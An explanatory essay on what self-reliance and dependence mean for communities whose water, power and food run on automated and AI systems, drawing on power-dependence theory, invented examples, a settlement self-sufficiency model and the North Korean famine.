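# What counts as self-reliance and dependence in automated societies

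## What does it mean to depend on a machine-run system?

Most people in industrial countries get their water, electricity and food through equipment that works without a person deciding each step. Pumps start when a tank runs low, generators raise their output when demand climbs, and shops reorder stock overnight. These are all automated systems, whether or not they use artificial intelligence (AI). An AI-run system is an automated system that makes decisions using a learned model, which is a program fitted to data, and not only rules that engineers wrote. Systems with and without AI now help supply essential resources, which are the things a population cannot go without for long: water, food, energy, basic medicine, and the means of distributing them.

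Long before computers, people asked how far a household, a town or a country could manage without outsiders. Some meant self-sufficiency, which is making everything one needs, including the tools and spare parts. Self-reliance is less strict, because a self-reliant community may trade and accept help from neighbours as long as it meets its needs by means that it controls and can keep going. Automation changes the question, because what a community might have to do without is now often the machinery that runs a service and the firm that maintains it. Sociologists and political scientists developed most of the concepts for this between the 1960s and 1980 to describe people and states, and the concepts also apply to machines with some adjustment.

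### Use, reliance and dependence

A town uses an automated water plant if the plant treats its water. It relies on the plant once people make plans that assume it will keep working, as when the council ends the night shift and the hospital never drills a well. It depends on the plant if it needs the water and could not readily get it another way. Reliance and dependence can occur separately, though in everyday speech all three words are nearly interchangeable. A commuter who plans around the same train every morning relies on it, but does not depend on it if a bus would serve just as well. A hospital patient depends on the ward's electricity even without ever having planned around it.

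To judge whether people depend on a system, we need to look at what happens when it stops, since how much they use it shows very little. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same test in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.ai. Their main subject was situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. They treated "reliance and dependency" as one of four amplifying factors, which are not disempowerment themselves but may make it more likely.

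A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-step scale of dependence. At "none", the chatbot is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. "Mild" covers habitual checking, or unease when acting alone. At "moderate", the user has difficulty functioning without the chatbot and is distressed when it is unavailable. At "severe", the user cannot function without it. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one step of a human's.

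Under the grading instructions, long conversations, repeated sessions, questions about every part of life and a plain preference for the chatbot are not evidence of dependency. The grader has to look for a statement that the user cannot cope, an account of trying to manage alone and failing, or a refusal of all other help. The researchers' central question is what happens when the AI is unavailable. If the user carries on as normal, the grade is "none", however many hours they spend with the chatbot. In one example, a candidate for medical board exams who has come to feel odd studying alone is rated only mild. A user who asks the chatbot whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat breakfast, and who is terrified of choosing without it, is rated severe.

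The researchers examined reliance more closely in 3,850 conversations graded moderate or severe. If those were all the conversations with such a grade, they made up about one in 390 of the whole sample. In most of them the user still had some human support, with gaps, but in about a quarter the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

The rule is good, but the grader is a weak tool for measuring dependence because it is given only one conversation at a time and has to rely on what the user explicitly says. A person who has never been through an outage has nothing to report, and could be deeply dependent without the conversation showing it. The figures therefore cover only dependence that people had noticed and described, among users of one chatbot in one week of December.

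Sharma and colleagues also hold that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Their example is a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains satellite positioning (GPS). The navigator still perceives the world accurately and acts on their own values, so Sharma and colleagues don't consider them disempowered. That seems right but incomplete. The navigator has lost an alternative to GPS and now depends on it more than before. If it fails, they could be stranded despite being well informed and true to their values.

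In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment for whole societies. They argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself establish that people have permanently lost their influence, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The older theory starts with replacement options.

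### Emerson's account of power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person. The same man may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" is an empty statement unless we specify over whom. Emerson proposed to start from dependence. A's dependence on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B can help or hinder, meaning how much A wants them, and falls as those goals become available to A elsewhere.

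He left the exact form of the function to empirical research and claimed to know only whether each variable raises or lowers dependence. Writing dependence as want divided by alternatives does no harm if the division isn't taken literally. He did insist on counting the cost of an alternative. An employee with another job offer nearby depends less on the current employer than one whose only other offer would require a long and expensive journey. Similarly, a town that could truck in all its water, but only at a price that would bankrupt it, has almost no alternative.

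Power follows from this. Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance on A's part that B could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to A's dependence on B:

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The word "potentially" matters because B's power shows only when B demands something that A does not want to give. A town can go twenty years without a dispute with the firm that supplies a plant's control system and still know little about how much that firm could extract if it tried. The firm also needs the town's fees, so a second equation describes the town's power over the firm. Emerson called the difference between the two a power advantage. A firm with a thousand customers usually needs any one of them less than that customer needs the firm.

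Emerson's theory describes power between persons and groups, so it needs adjusting for machines. A pump controller makes no demands. Only someone who can keep it from working, such as its maker, the holder of the software licence or the only company that repairs it, can have power over the town through it. A lightning strike on the control room can cut off just as much water without giving anybody power. Depending on a machine is therefore different from being subject to a person's unchecked power to interfere, which philosophers call domination, even when the two occur together.

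The two variables, applied to both parties, give four ways to balance a lopsided relation. A town could want less from the plant by mending leaks and using rainwater on its gardens. It could develop alternatives, such as a well, hand-operated valves or a second supplier. It could try to matter more to the firm, perhaps by becoming the customer that the firm shows to visitors. Or it could join with other towns and bargain as a group, so that the firm can no longer risk losing any one of them.

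Emerson distinguished all of this from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. A council that stops minding the yearly rise in its licence fee makes its own life easier without reducing the firm's power.

The account leaves out how long a failure lasts. It gives each party one level of dependence at a time, but the loss on the first morning of a failure may be very different from the loss a month later.

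### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye begin *Power and Interdependence* (2012), first published in 1977, by distinguishing connection from dependence. A country that imports all its oil is likely to depend more on an uninterrupted flow than a country that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of the same value, because losing the oil would do more harm.

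They then divide that cost into sensitivity, the loss from an outside change before anyone adjusts their policies, and vulnerability, the loss that remains after they adjust. Suppose two countries each import 35 per cent of their petroleum. A price jump may hurt both equally at first, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is more vulnerable. For the same reason, they object to inferring vulnerability from import statistics. The United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but they argue that this figure did not show how vulnerable the country was without an estimate of how much time and money substitutes would require. Similarly, a count of water plants that run on automated controls does not show how vulnerable a society is to losing those controls.

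In a hypothetical example, two towns, Alder and Birch, each have 10,000 people and an automated plant that delivers 2,000 cubic metres of water a day, or 200 litres per person. One night the control system fails in both towns. Gravity still carries 500 cubic metres a day through each plant, but the other 1,500 stop.

Alder kept its hand-operated valves and drills its staff in using them. After two days, its operators can run the plant by hand at 1,700 cubic metres a day, with extra shifts costing €2,000 a day. Birch removed its valves years ago and let the people who understood them retire. It can only hire tankers, which start on the fifth day and bring 300 cubic metres a day at a cost of €6,000. The repair takes 30 days, and both towns value each missing cubic metre at €30.

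| Invented figures | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall before any adaptation (sensitivity) | 1,500 m³ a day, 75% | 1,500 m³ a day, 75% |
| Days until adaptation takes effect | 2 | 4 |
| Shortfall after adaptation (vulnerability) | 300 m³ a day, 15% | 1,200 m³ a day, 60% |
| Water missing over 30 days | 11,400 m³ | 37,200 m³ |
| Cost of adapting | €56,000 | €156,000 |
| Total loss | €398,000 | €1,272,000 |

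Over thirty days, Alder's shortfall is 11,400 cubic metres (two days at 1,500 plus 28 at 300) and Birch's is 37,200 (four days at 1,500 plus 26 at 1,200). A town that did nothing would fall short by 45,000. On the first morning, people in both towns had 50 litres each. A week later, people in Alder had 170 litres and people in Birch had 80. The towns differ in fallback capacity, which is the equipment, skill and staff needed to run a service without its usual automation. Endurance, which is how long Alder could keep this up without outside help, is a separate matter that depends on things like its stock of chlorine.

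The totals also allow Emerson's equation to be expressed in euros. Suppose that only one firm can repair the control system, and that it names its fee on the first morning. Alder would do better to refuse any fee above €398,000 and go without the system for the month, while Birch would be rational to pay more than three times as much, even though the firm, the software and the fault are the same in both towns. Keohane and Nye reach a parallel conclusion about states. They argue that differences in vulnerability are a better guide to bargaining strength than differences in sensitivity, because a party that can change its policy without much loss will do so. They add that the stronger side does not always get its way, since the weaker side may care more about the outcome or be more united.

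The same split appears in individuals. One example Sharma and colleagues give their grader is a person with chronic anxiety who has turned to the chatbot three or four times a week for six months. When it is unavailable, this person texts a partner or does breathing exercises, which is harder and takes longer, but works. The case counts as moderate on the scale. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the person has a good deal of sensitivity but fairly low vulnerability, and a single grade cannot show both.

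Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, did not accept the terms "sensitivity" and "vulnerability". He pointed out that "dependence" has had two meanings for centuries. It can mean that one thing affects another, or that someone needs something that would be hard to do without. He found the second meaning in Machiavelli, Montesquieu and Adam Smith, and in a seventeenth-century remark about depending on foreign countries for hemp. "Vulnerability" was therefore a new label for what writers on world affairs had nearly always meant by dependence, while "sensitivity" implied nothing about how hard a relationship would be to break. He thought that scholars who extended "dependence" to cover sensitivity needed to justify doing so and had not.

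In Baldwin's sense, Alder hardly depends on its automation, because it had two bad days and then a tolerable month. That usage is probably right for trade in hemp or bauxite. Essential resources are a harder case, since the first two days can do damage that no later adaptation repairs. If patients at a dialysis clinic in Alder need treatment on Sunday, it doesn't help them that somebody opens the valves on Tuesday. Vulnerability is the better measure of dependence in the strict sense, but sensitivity also needs watching where serious harm can occur before people adapt.

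Baldwin also revived an argument from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that a country's gain from trade is the same as the loss it would suffer if the trade stopped. This applies to automation too. A town that benefits from an automated plant would lose those benefits if the plant stopped, so the plant's usefulness makes the town dependent on it.

A town's dependence can grow after it automates, because Hirschman's equation compares the present arrangement with whatever alternatives exist on the day of the stoppage. When Alder and Birch first automated, both still had their valves, and a failure would have cost them the same. Birch's exposure grew later, when it scrapped the old equipment. If Alder spends €40,000 a year on upkeep and drills, Birch saves that sum but loses €874,000 more in a month-long failure, so it comes out ahead only if such failures happen less often than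 about once in 22 years. Scrapping the equipment may be a sensible bet, but it is a separate decision from automating, and a council could easily make it without noticing.

### Indirect dependence

People who refuse to use a system can still depend on it indirectly, through suppliers, customers and services that use it. In another invented example, a village that refuses to use automated equipment needs 100 cubic metres of water a day. It draws 40 from its own spring and buys 60 from a plant like Birch's. When the plant's controls fail and it reduces all its customers' supplies by the same proportion, the village receives only 15 of the 60 cubic metres it buys, leaving it 45 per cent short of its total need. If it had bought from a plant like Alder's, the shortfall would have dropped to 9 per cent once the operators had the valves working.

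Most of the village's vulnerability depends on decisions other people made about valves and training. But the village could itself reduce the 45 per cent to 15 with a second spring yielding 30 cubic metres, whatever happened at the plant.

In *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution*, an opinion piece for the business magazine Fast Company, Heilweil argues that for many people, the choice to use AI will fall to their employers, the companies they buy from and the platforms that provide basic services. AI companies sell heavily to other businesses and to government, so much of the use will be invisible to the person at the end of the chain. She offers no measurements, and people can be unable to avoid a technology without depending on it. If a shop uses a chatbot to answer customers' letters and the chatbot fails, a clerk can answer them instead. A failure affects the person at the end of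 the chain only to the extent that nobody along the way can make up for it. To know whether a person who avoids AI still depends on it for water or light, we need to look at what the learned models in those services do.

### What makes the decisions in essential services

Conventional control makes most of the fast decisions in an electricity grid. Protective relays open circuit breakers in a fraction of a second when the current passes a limit that an engineer set. Other equipment makes small adjustments to generators' output to hold the grid's frequency steady. To search for the cheapest mix of power stations that keeps the lines within their limits, scheduling software solves equations that people wrote. These automated systems can be very sophisticated, but they do not need a learned model.

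Learned models are used mainly to forecast and advise. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an August 2025 white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, credits machine learning with more accurate forecasts. It also describes decision-support systems that can give control-room staff information and recommendations in real time, though the operators still make the decisions. Seong Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides on research at a United States national laboratory, describes a similar division of labour, in which AI assists the operator by cutting repetitive tasks and putting raw data in context. The slides also present a tool that applies a model to the alarms reaching a control room. The model runs on the premises, which matters for dependence because losing the connection to an outside supplier need not stop it.

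Kroposki (2025), who directs a power-systems centre at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, says in the talk *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that energy systems have used AI for decades and that the new part is generative AI, the kind that produces text. But his list of earlier techniques begins with expert systems, which typically apply rules that engineers took down from specialists. A grid that has used AI for decades in this sense may therefore have run on written rules for many of those years, which makes it automated but not AI-run. The International Society of Automation (2025) also separates generative AI from classical machine learning in its briefing on industrial control, and proposes "bright-line criteria" for which uses are acceptable.

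A modern grid appears to depend much more on its relays, which are its oldest automation, than on its learned models, which are its newest. If the models are used for forecasting and stopped working tomorrow, operators could fall back on older statistical methods, or on last week's demand adjusted for the weather, and hold more generating capacity in reserve to cover the larger errors. That would cost money but would not necessarily cause blackouts. Losing the relays would be far worse, because no person can open a breaker in a few hundredths of a second.

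That judgement depends on there being a tolerable substitute for the forecasts, which matter most in unusual conditions. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, according to Kroposki, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in the extreme case. Any method that learns from earlier winters, whether it relies on a neural network or an engineer's experience, has little evidence about such conditions. The advice also has more influence than its formal status suggests if operators have no time to check it.

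Water treatment has a similar structure. Conventional controllers typically hold tank levels, pressures and chemical doses at set values, while people choose the values, test the water and respond to alarms. A learned model might forecast demand or adjust a dose as the river changes. Cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, led by the American agency CISA, issued joint guidance on such additions on 3 December 2025. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) deals with AI in the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. Inside Telecom's trade-press report, *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, lists power grids, water treatment and transport among the areas the guidance covers.

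The first risks CISA and its partners name are that models of a process may drift over time and that safety procedures may be bypassed. Drift is specific to learned models. A model fitted to last year's river can grow steadily worse as the river changes, without any visible fault, whereas a written rule such as "stop the pump at three metres" will mean the same thing in ten years. The guidance is good evidence that the agencies expect AI in such plants, but it does not show how many plants already use a learned model to set a dose.

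In food and logistics, the line between AI-run systems and other systems often falls within a single machine or office. A cold store that switches on its compressor at four degrees follows a fixed rule. In a sprayer that uses a camera to tell weeds from crops, a learned model controls which nozzles open, but the farmer still decides what to plant and when to spray. A grocer's computer that orders more rice when stock falls below 200 bags is ordinary software. If it orders according to a sales forecast learned from past purchases, it is an AI-run system, though the shopper sees the same full shelf. In either case, buyers, dispatchers and drivers deal with the exceptions. A shop that loses its forecast can go back to the 200-bag rule by the afternoon, but a shop that loses its stock records has to have staff count the stock.

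The label "AI" hides these differences, and people in these industries also use it loosely. A manager at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, told Utility Dive that executives who had doubted AI five years earlier were now using "cloud computing, drones, and AI in innovative projects". A utility can depend on each of these three separately. If it keeps its maps and work orders on a remote company's servers, it will lose access to them when the connection fails, whether or not it uses a machine-learning model.

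## How much must a community make for itself to be self-sufficient?

A community that does not want to depend on outside suppliers could try to make what it needs, but nearly everything it makes requires something else. Bread requires flour, a flour mill requires bearings, and bearings require good steel and a machine precise enough to grind it. A village that grows and mills its own wheat but buys its bearings can feed itself only until the bearings wear out. A community is therefore fully self-sufficient only if it can make everything in the supply network, including the tools and parts.

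The best-known description of such a network is *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958), by an American campaigner for free markets. It traces an ordinary pencil back to cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi, and even the coffee that the loggers drank. Read claimed that no single person knew how to make a pencil, although millions helped make it and nobody directed them. He used this to argue that governments should leave markets alone, but one can accept the description without accepting that conclusion.

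A long chain of suppliers doesn't necessarily mean deep dependence. A pencil factory that loses its Mississippi clay, for example, can probably buy clay elsewhere. But a long chain is a serious problem for people who want to do without suppliers altogether, because they have to replace every one.

### A toaster from raw materials

Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried to make a toaster from scratch. *How to make a toaster* (Usborne, 2009) recounts that Thwaites bought one for £3.94, took it apart and counted 404 parts in at least 36 materials. His rules were that his own toaster had to look and work like the one from the shop, and that he had to do everything himself, starting from raw materials. He soon cut the materials to five: steel, copper, mica, nickel and plastic.

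For the steel, he collected iron ore from a former mine in Gloucestershire that had become a tourist attraction. He built a furnace out of a chimney pot inside a metal dustbin, with a leaf blower as the bellows, but the lump it produced shattered when he hammered it. He then heated ore in a microwave oven at full power and got a piece of iron the size of a 10p coin. He repeated this many times, ruining three ovens, until he had enough iron for the frame of the grill and the lever that lifts the toast. He got copper for the plug's pins by running mains electricity through water from an old mine on Anglesey, and he cut mica out of a Scottish rock with a penknife.

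He could not make the other two materials, nickel and plastic, from raw materials. The nearest nickel mine he could find was in Siberia, so he bought Canadian nickel coins on eBay and melted them into a heating element. The oil company BP would not give him a jug of crude oil, and the plastic he made from potato starch fell apart, so he melted down plastic rubbish he found dumped near his home, including an old baby seat.

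He also relied heavily on other people's knowledge. In his TED talk *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites (2010) recalled that a professor at the Royal School of Mines had explained steelmaking to him. Modern metallurgy textbooks were useless because they assume the reader has a smelting plant, but a centuries-old book helped. He found that he needed older techniques as he worked at smaller scales.

After nine months of this, Thwaites had produced 28 parts. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009) puts the cost at £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price, which probably excludes his own labour. When he first plugged the toaster in, the heating element melted. He told Usborne it had worked for about half a second, but in the talk he said five seconds.

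On his web page *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2010) conceded that he had "cheated quite a lot". He had meant to use only pre-industrial tools but found that impossible, and he came to see the trains, Wikipedia and even his shoes as a kind of cheating. A teacher writing for the economics website Econlib (2013) thought students were wrong to call the project a success at all. As an attempt at self-sufficiency, it failed. Even a perfect copy of a toaster would have needed mains electricity, which also powered the microwave and the copper extraction.

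A community would not necessarily do as badly as Thwaites, who worked alone and without training. A few hundred people, including a metallurgist and an electrician, would have made better iron and probably a working toaster, but they would still have had no nickel. Skill and numbers help with the difficult work in a production network, but much less with getting materials that are not in the ground where people live.

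He also chose a hard target. As he pointed out, toasting bread over a fire would have been much easier. A community that needs cooked food can meet that need in many more ways than one that needs an electric toaster, so how much it must make for itself depends partly on how narrowly it defines its needs.

### Coverage, networks and endurance

A settlement on another planet is a useful case for measuring self-sufficiency, because everything from outside arrives by ship and has a known weight. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), by a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, judges a settlement's self-sufficiency by three quantities: product coverage, continuing imports per resident, and endurance. It connects them with a model of the production network.

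Product coverage is the share of the current demand for one type of product that local production meets. If a settlement needs Q tonnes of pipe a year, to replace worn pipe and to grow, and makes P tonnes, then

coverage = P / Q, up to a maximum of 1

The maximum matters because a surplus of pipe cannot make up for a shortage of sensors. For the same reason, Turyshev objects to measuring independence by the share of a settlement's total mass that comes from local materials. Most of that mass may be rock piled up as a radiation shield.

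Even full coverage of a product does not make its users independent of imports. Turyshev models a plant that takes three years to reach its full output of 100 tonnes a year. Over ten years, the plant cuts the settlement's imports from 1,000 tonnes of the product to 419 tonnes, made up of the plant itself, finished goods during the slow start, process inputs and support such as replacement power equipment. Once the plant runs at full output, coverage is 1 and the settlement stops importing the finished product, but the plant still needs 16.1 tonnes of imported inputs and support every year, 84 per cent less than the settlement imported before.

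The production network shows what a community has to make in order to have anything left over. Take an invented settlement that makes only steel and machine parts. Making a tonne of steel wears out 0.05 tonnes of parts, and making a tonne of parts uses two tonnes of steel. People want 70 tonnes of steel and 10 tonnes of parts a year for building and repairs. If x is total steel and y is total parts, then

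x = 70 + 2y  
y = 10 + 0.05x

The solution is 100 tonnes of steel and 15 tonnes of parts. The extra 30 tonnes of steel go into the parts, and the extra 5 tonnes of parts replace those that steelmaking wears out.

Now suppose that the ore is harder, and that each tonne of steel wears out half a tonne of parts. Making 100 tonnes of steel would wear out 50 tonnes of parts, and replacing those would take all 100 tonnes, leaving the settlement no steel for anything else. Turyshev's general condition, which covers any number of products, excludes networks like this, which consume everything they produce. It also requires enough energy and plant capacity to make the amounts needed. But he warns that meeting the condition in a calculation does not mean that anybody knows how to make a semiconductor or a drug on site.

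The third quantity, endurance, is a matter of time. For a stock s, a yearly use q and a local output P,

endurance = s / (q − P), when q is greater than P

A community never runs out of a good that it makes at least as fast as it uses, although it may run out of something else. Suppose a settlement makes 95 per cent of its goods by weight but imports the electronic controllers that run its machinery. It has 12 controllers in store, uses 4 a year and makes none, so it can last 12 / 4 = 3 years without imports. The same calculation gives longer times for three other hypothetical supplies.

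| Supply | In store | Used per year | Made per year | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 12 | 4 | 0 | 3 years |
| Courses of antibiotics | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 5 years, if they keep |
| Pump seals | 90 | 20 | 5 | 6 years |
| Grain, in tonnes | 200 | 300 | 310 | Does not run out |

If the settlement cannot do without any of the four, it can last only until the first one runs out. Making furniture could raise the share of locally made goods from 95 to 99 per cent, but the limit would still be three years. Making one controller a year would raise it to four. Making three a year would make the controllers last twelve years, but the antibiotics would run out before then. Turyshev similarly argues that a factory that is 99 per cent local by mass can still depend completely on the last 1 per cent of electronics, seals, catalysts or drugs.

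Three years is also an average. Turyshev sizes stocks of spares by treating failures as random events that occur at a steady average rate. On that assumption, the settlement has about a 42 per cent chance of needing a thirteenth controller within three years, and a 6 per cent chance of needing it within two. He also subtracts any reserve that must stay untouched. If the settlement must always keep two controllers for emergencies, only ten are usable and its average endurance falls to two and a half years.

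Repairing machines can do more than storing spares to keep a community going without deliveries. In one of Turyshev's cases, a settlement has 20 machines that each last 30 years on average, and it gets no deliveries for five years. Without repairs, it needs eight spares to be 99 per cent sure of not running out. If people on site can fix a broken machine in about five weeks, one spare is enough.

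A list of finished goods doesn't show how much equipment a community must replace each year or how much electricity it needs to make that equipment. Turyshev's reference settlement needs 30 tonnes of equipment for each of its 1,000 residents, and about 5 per cent of its equipment wears out each year. If it starts with 3,000 tonnes and makes 1,000 tonnes a year, it never reaches the 30,000 it needs, because at around 19,900 tonnes the yearly wear equals the yearly output. Making all its replacements and additions locally also raises its average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. These figures rest on assumed equipment lifetimes, and no settlement exists to test them against, but wear limits any workshop on Earth in the same way.

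### North Korea

A country has far more land, people and skills than a settlement of a thousand, so national self-sufficiency might seem a more reasonable aim. North Korea is the obvious test. Its official doctrine, *juche*, dates from a 1955 speech by Kim Il Sung, and economic independence is one of its central principles. *Juche* is usually translated as self-reliance, but it often came closer to self-sufficiency, since the government aimed to build a complete industrial economy at home and grow the country's own food.

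North Korea's food supply still depended on imports. The country is mountainous, with a short growing season, and it raised its harvests with heavy use of chemical fertiliser, electric irrigation pumps and tractors. It had almost no oil of its own. The Soviet Union and China supplied fuel on favourable terms, and Soviet aid had built or equipped many of the power stations and factories. Some fertiliser was imported, and the domestic plants that made the rest needed fuel, electricity and spare parts. A table of grain production would have shown high coverage despite these imports, much as Turyshev's plant reaches full coverage while receiving 16.1 tonnes of supplies every year.

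Around 1990 the Soviet government began to demand payment at world prices in hard currency, which North Korea did not have, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their late-1980s level. Fertiliser became scarce, and pumps and tractors stood idle. Coal mines needed electricity and power stations needed coal, so each shortage made the other worse. Harvests were already falling when severe floods struck in 1995. Estimates of deaths in the famine of the mid-1990s range from several hundred thousand to more than two million.

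North Korea's famine had other causes besides the loss of Soviet supplies. Floods destroyed crops and grain stores, China cut its cheap grain sales for a time, and the government controlled who received food and was slow to ask for help. A different government with the same shortage might have lost far fewer people. The case still shows that growing most of its own food gives a country little protection if the harvest depends on fuel and fertiliser that it cannot replace at home.

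South Korea imports nearly all its oil and most of its grain, so by any measure of production it is less self-sufficient in essential resources than North Korea tried to be. But it earns foreign currency from exports and can buy from many countries, so losing one supplier would harm it much less once it had adapted. North Korea had worked hard to import fewer kinds of goods, but it had too few ways to replace its remaining suppliers.

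### Control over one's means, with exchange

In the 1970s, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung counted North Korea's *juche* among the existing examples of self-reliance, though North Korea did poorly by his own definition of the term. In *Toward Self-Reliance and Global Interdependence*, a report for two Canadian government bodies, Galtung (1978) asked that people develop their own abilities until they could be self-sufficient in a crisis. He explicitly distinguished self-reliance from autarchy, or complete self-sufficiency, and said it did not mean giving up trade.

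Galtung proposed that a community should first try to produce locally whatever it needs. If it cannot, it should look within its own country, then to countries in the same region at a similar level of development, and only then to the rich industrial countries. He argued that people learn from having to solve problems themselves, and that a country that sells one raw material and buys everything else leaves most of its own talents and resources unused. He also argued that a country that can produce for itself is harder for others to coerce.

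He wanted to reduce trade in which one side sells raw materials and the other sells manufactured goods. A country that exchanges oil for tractors gains little new skill, while exchanging tractors for transistors develops industry on both sides, provided the terms are reasonable. He thought this second kind of trade, among equals, was entirely compatible with self-reliance.

Galtung (1977) argued in the journal *Interrogations* that resisting economic pressure requires the ability to produce for basic needs, so that nobody can use food as a weapon in a crisis, but does not require absolute self-sufficiency. A paper in the archive of UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, similarly sets the minimum as increasing self-sufficiency in basic needs such as drinking water, food and shelter. It adds that larger units can be more self-reliant than smaller ones, so a village needs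 more outside exchange than a region does.

In *Human Scale Development* (1991), written with Antonio Elizalde and Martin Hopenhayn, the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef took a related view. He understood self-reliance as interdependence among equals, built up from local communities, and not as isolation. He also distinguished needs from what he called satisfiers. Needs such as subsistence and protection are few and much the same everywhere, while satisfiers, the means by which people meet those needs, vary. A community that confuses the two will think it needs an electric toaster when it needs a way to cook. Seeing the difference reveals alternatives, and in Emerson's account having alternatives reduces dependence.

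If Galtung's position requires a community to be able to become fully self-sufficient in a crisis, the community must keep mines, furnaces and machine tools in reserve, and self-reliance becomes almost the same as self-sufficiency. The more workable reading requires the community to be able to supply only essential resources, and only for long enough to find new trading partners. North Korea's farms would have needed several years' worth of fertiliser and fuel, or a way of farming that used less of both, which would have been expensive but far cheaper than permanently producing everything the country used.

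Equality between partners limits how much one side can extract from the other, but two equally poor neighbours can still lose their harvests to the same drought. A country that refuses a bargain with a richer supplier also gives up whatever it would have gained. Galtung accepted that loss for the sake of autonomy. Whether a country should accept it depends on what it would lose if the supplier withdrew, so his strictness about food is easier to defend than a general preference for local goods.

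### Can local automation make a community more independent?

Galtung also called self-reliance "a system in search of a technology", and some people think the technology now exists. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, expect climate change to make large grids and distant data centres unreliable. They propose small communities with their own power, indoor farms and on-site AI that balances electricity, water and food, forecasts shortages weeks ahead and routes waste heat to crops. They offer no working example. Their plan also relies on existing global supply chains and assembly lines to build the communities, and they do not explain how residents would replace the equipment afterwards.

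That omission is serious, but it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a village pumps its water with a diesel generator that burns 100 litres a day. If deliveries stop, its full 3,000-litre tank will last 30 days. The village then installs solar panels, batteries and three inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind the pumps use. If an inverter lasts ten years on average, the village uses 0.3 a year, so two spares will last about 6.7 years (2 / 0.3), assuming the panels and batteries last at least as long.

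The village now depends on electronics instead of fuel. It needed fuel every month but needs new electronics only every few years, and it has about eighty times as long to find another supplier. This makes the village more self-reliant, at least if nobody can disable the inverters remotely. It is no more self-sufficient in the full sense, because it could make neither the generator nor the inverters. Turyshev warns of the opposite outcome, in which local processing replaces a dependence on shipments with a dependence on one plant controller that nobody on site can replace. The village avoids this mainly by keeping two spare inverters.

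An AI model that runs on a local computer improves endurance in a similar way. The village can keep using it without an outside connection until the hardware breaks, which may take years, and can store a spare computer. The village cannot make a replacement, because advanced chips come from a handful of very complex factories.

The village may not need the model to manage its essential resources. Zhu and Zhu argue that communities require AI because people react too slowly to sudden changes in supply and demand. But ordinary controllers with fixed rules can do the fast switching, as relays do in a large grid. Forecasting next month's shortage and deciding who gets less water are slower jobs that people with a notebook can do, though less well than the model.

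A local model might matter more as a store of knowledge. Turyshev insists that a test of independence must count access to experts on Earth as outside support, and a model could replace some of that access. It would also weaken Read's claim about the pencil, because one machine could hold written instructions for more of the steps than any one person knows. Thwaites's experience suggests that knowledge alone is not enough. Better advice might have saved him a furnace and three microwaves, but it would not have given him a source of nickel in Lewisham. In a comment on his website about a friend's story on the subject, he doubted that anyone could build a smartphone in one lifetime, even with perfect knowledge.

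Some kinds of automated growing create much more dependence than others. A timer that opens an irrigation valve in a field saves labour, and if it breaks, someone can open the valve by hand. An indoor farm replaces the sun with lamps. In Turyshev's reference settlement, crop lighting alone averages 6.67 megawatts for 1,000 people, more than half of all the electricity used outside manufacturing. That is 6.67 kilowatts per person, many times what a typical European uses at home. The settlement also has 3 tonnes of growing equipment per resident, with an assumed life of 20 years, so it must replace about 150 kilograms per person every year. Settlers on Mars have little choice but to grow crops indoors. On Earth, a village that moves its crops from a field to an indoor farm may gain protection from frost and drought, but it takes on a large new need for power and parts.

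Exchange among equals can reduce the number of spare parts each community needs. The village with three inverters should expect one or two failures in five years, but to be 99 per cent sure of lasting that long, it needs five spares by Turyshev's method. Ten such villages would need 50 spares if each kept its own, but only 25 if they shared, because all ten are very unlikely to have bad luck at once. Sharing gives them the same security for half the price, without any of them making an inverter. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Ten villages that buy the same model also share any defect in its software, and a single fault could use up the whole store in a day.

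## Is depending on a machine the same as depending on whoever controls it?

In *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished dependence on things from dependence on people. A flooded river, for example, can keep a traveller from getting home, but it has no intentions, and nobody can flatter or bribe it. Rousseau thought dependence on things comes from nature, has no moral character and leaves freedom intact. Dependence on people comes from society, and he believed it corrupts both sides. The weaker person has to please the stronger, who comes to need servants and followers and has to manage their opinions.

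Rousseau concluded that a child should be constrained by physical obstacles and never by an adult's whims. He hoped that law could constrain adults in the same way. If no individual could bend the laws, just as no one can bend the laws of nature, then people living under them would again depend on things rather than on other people.

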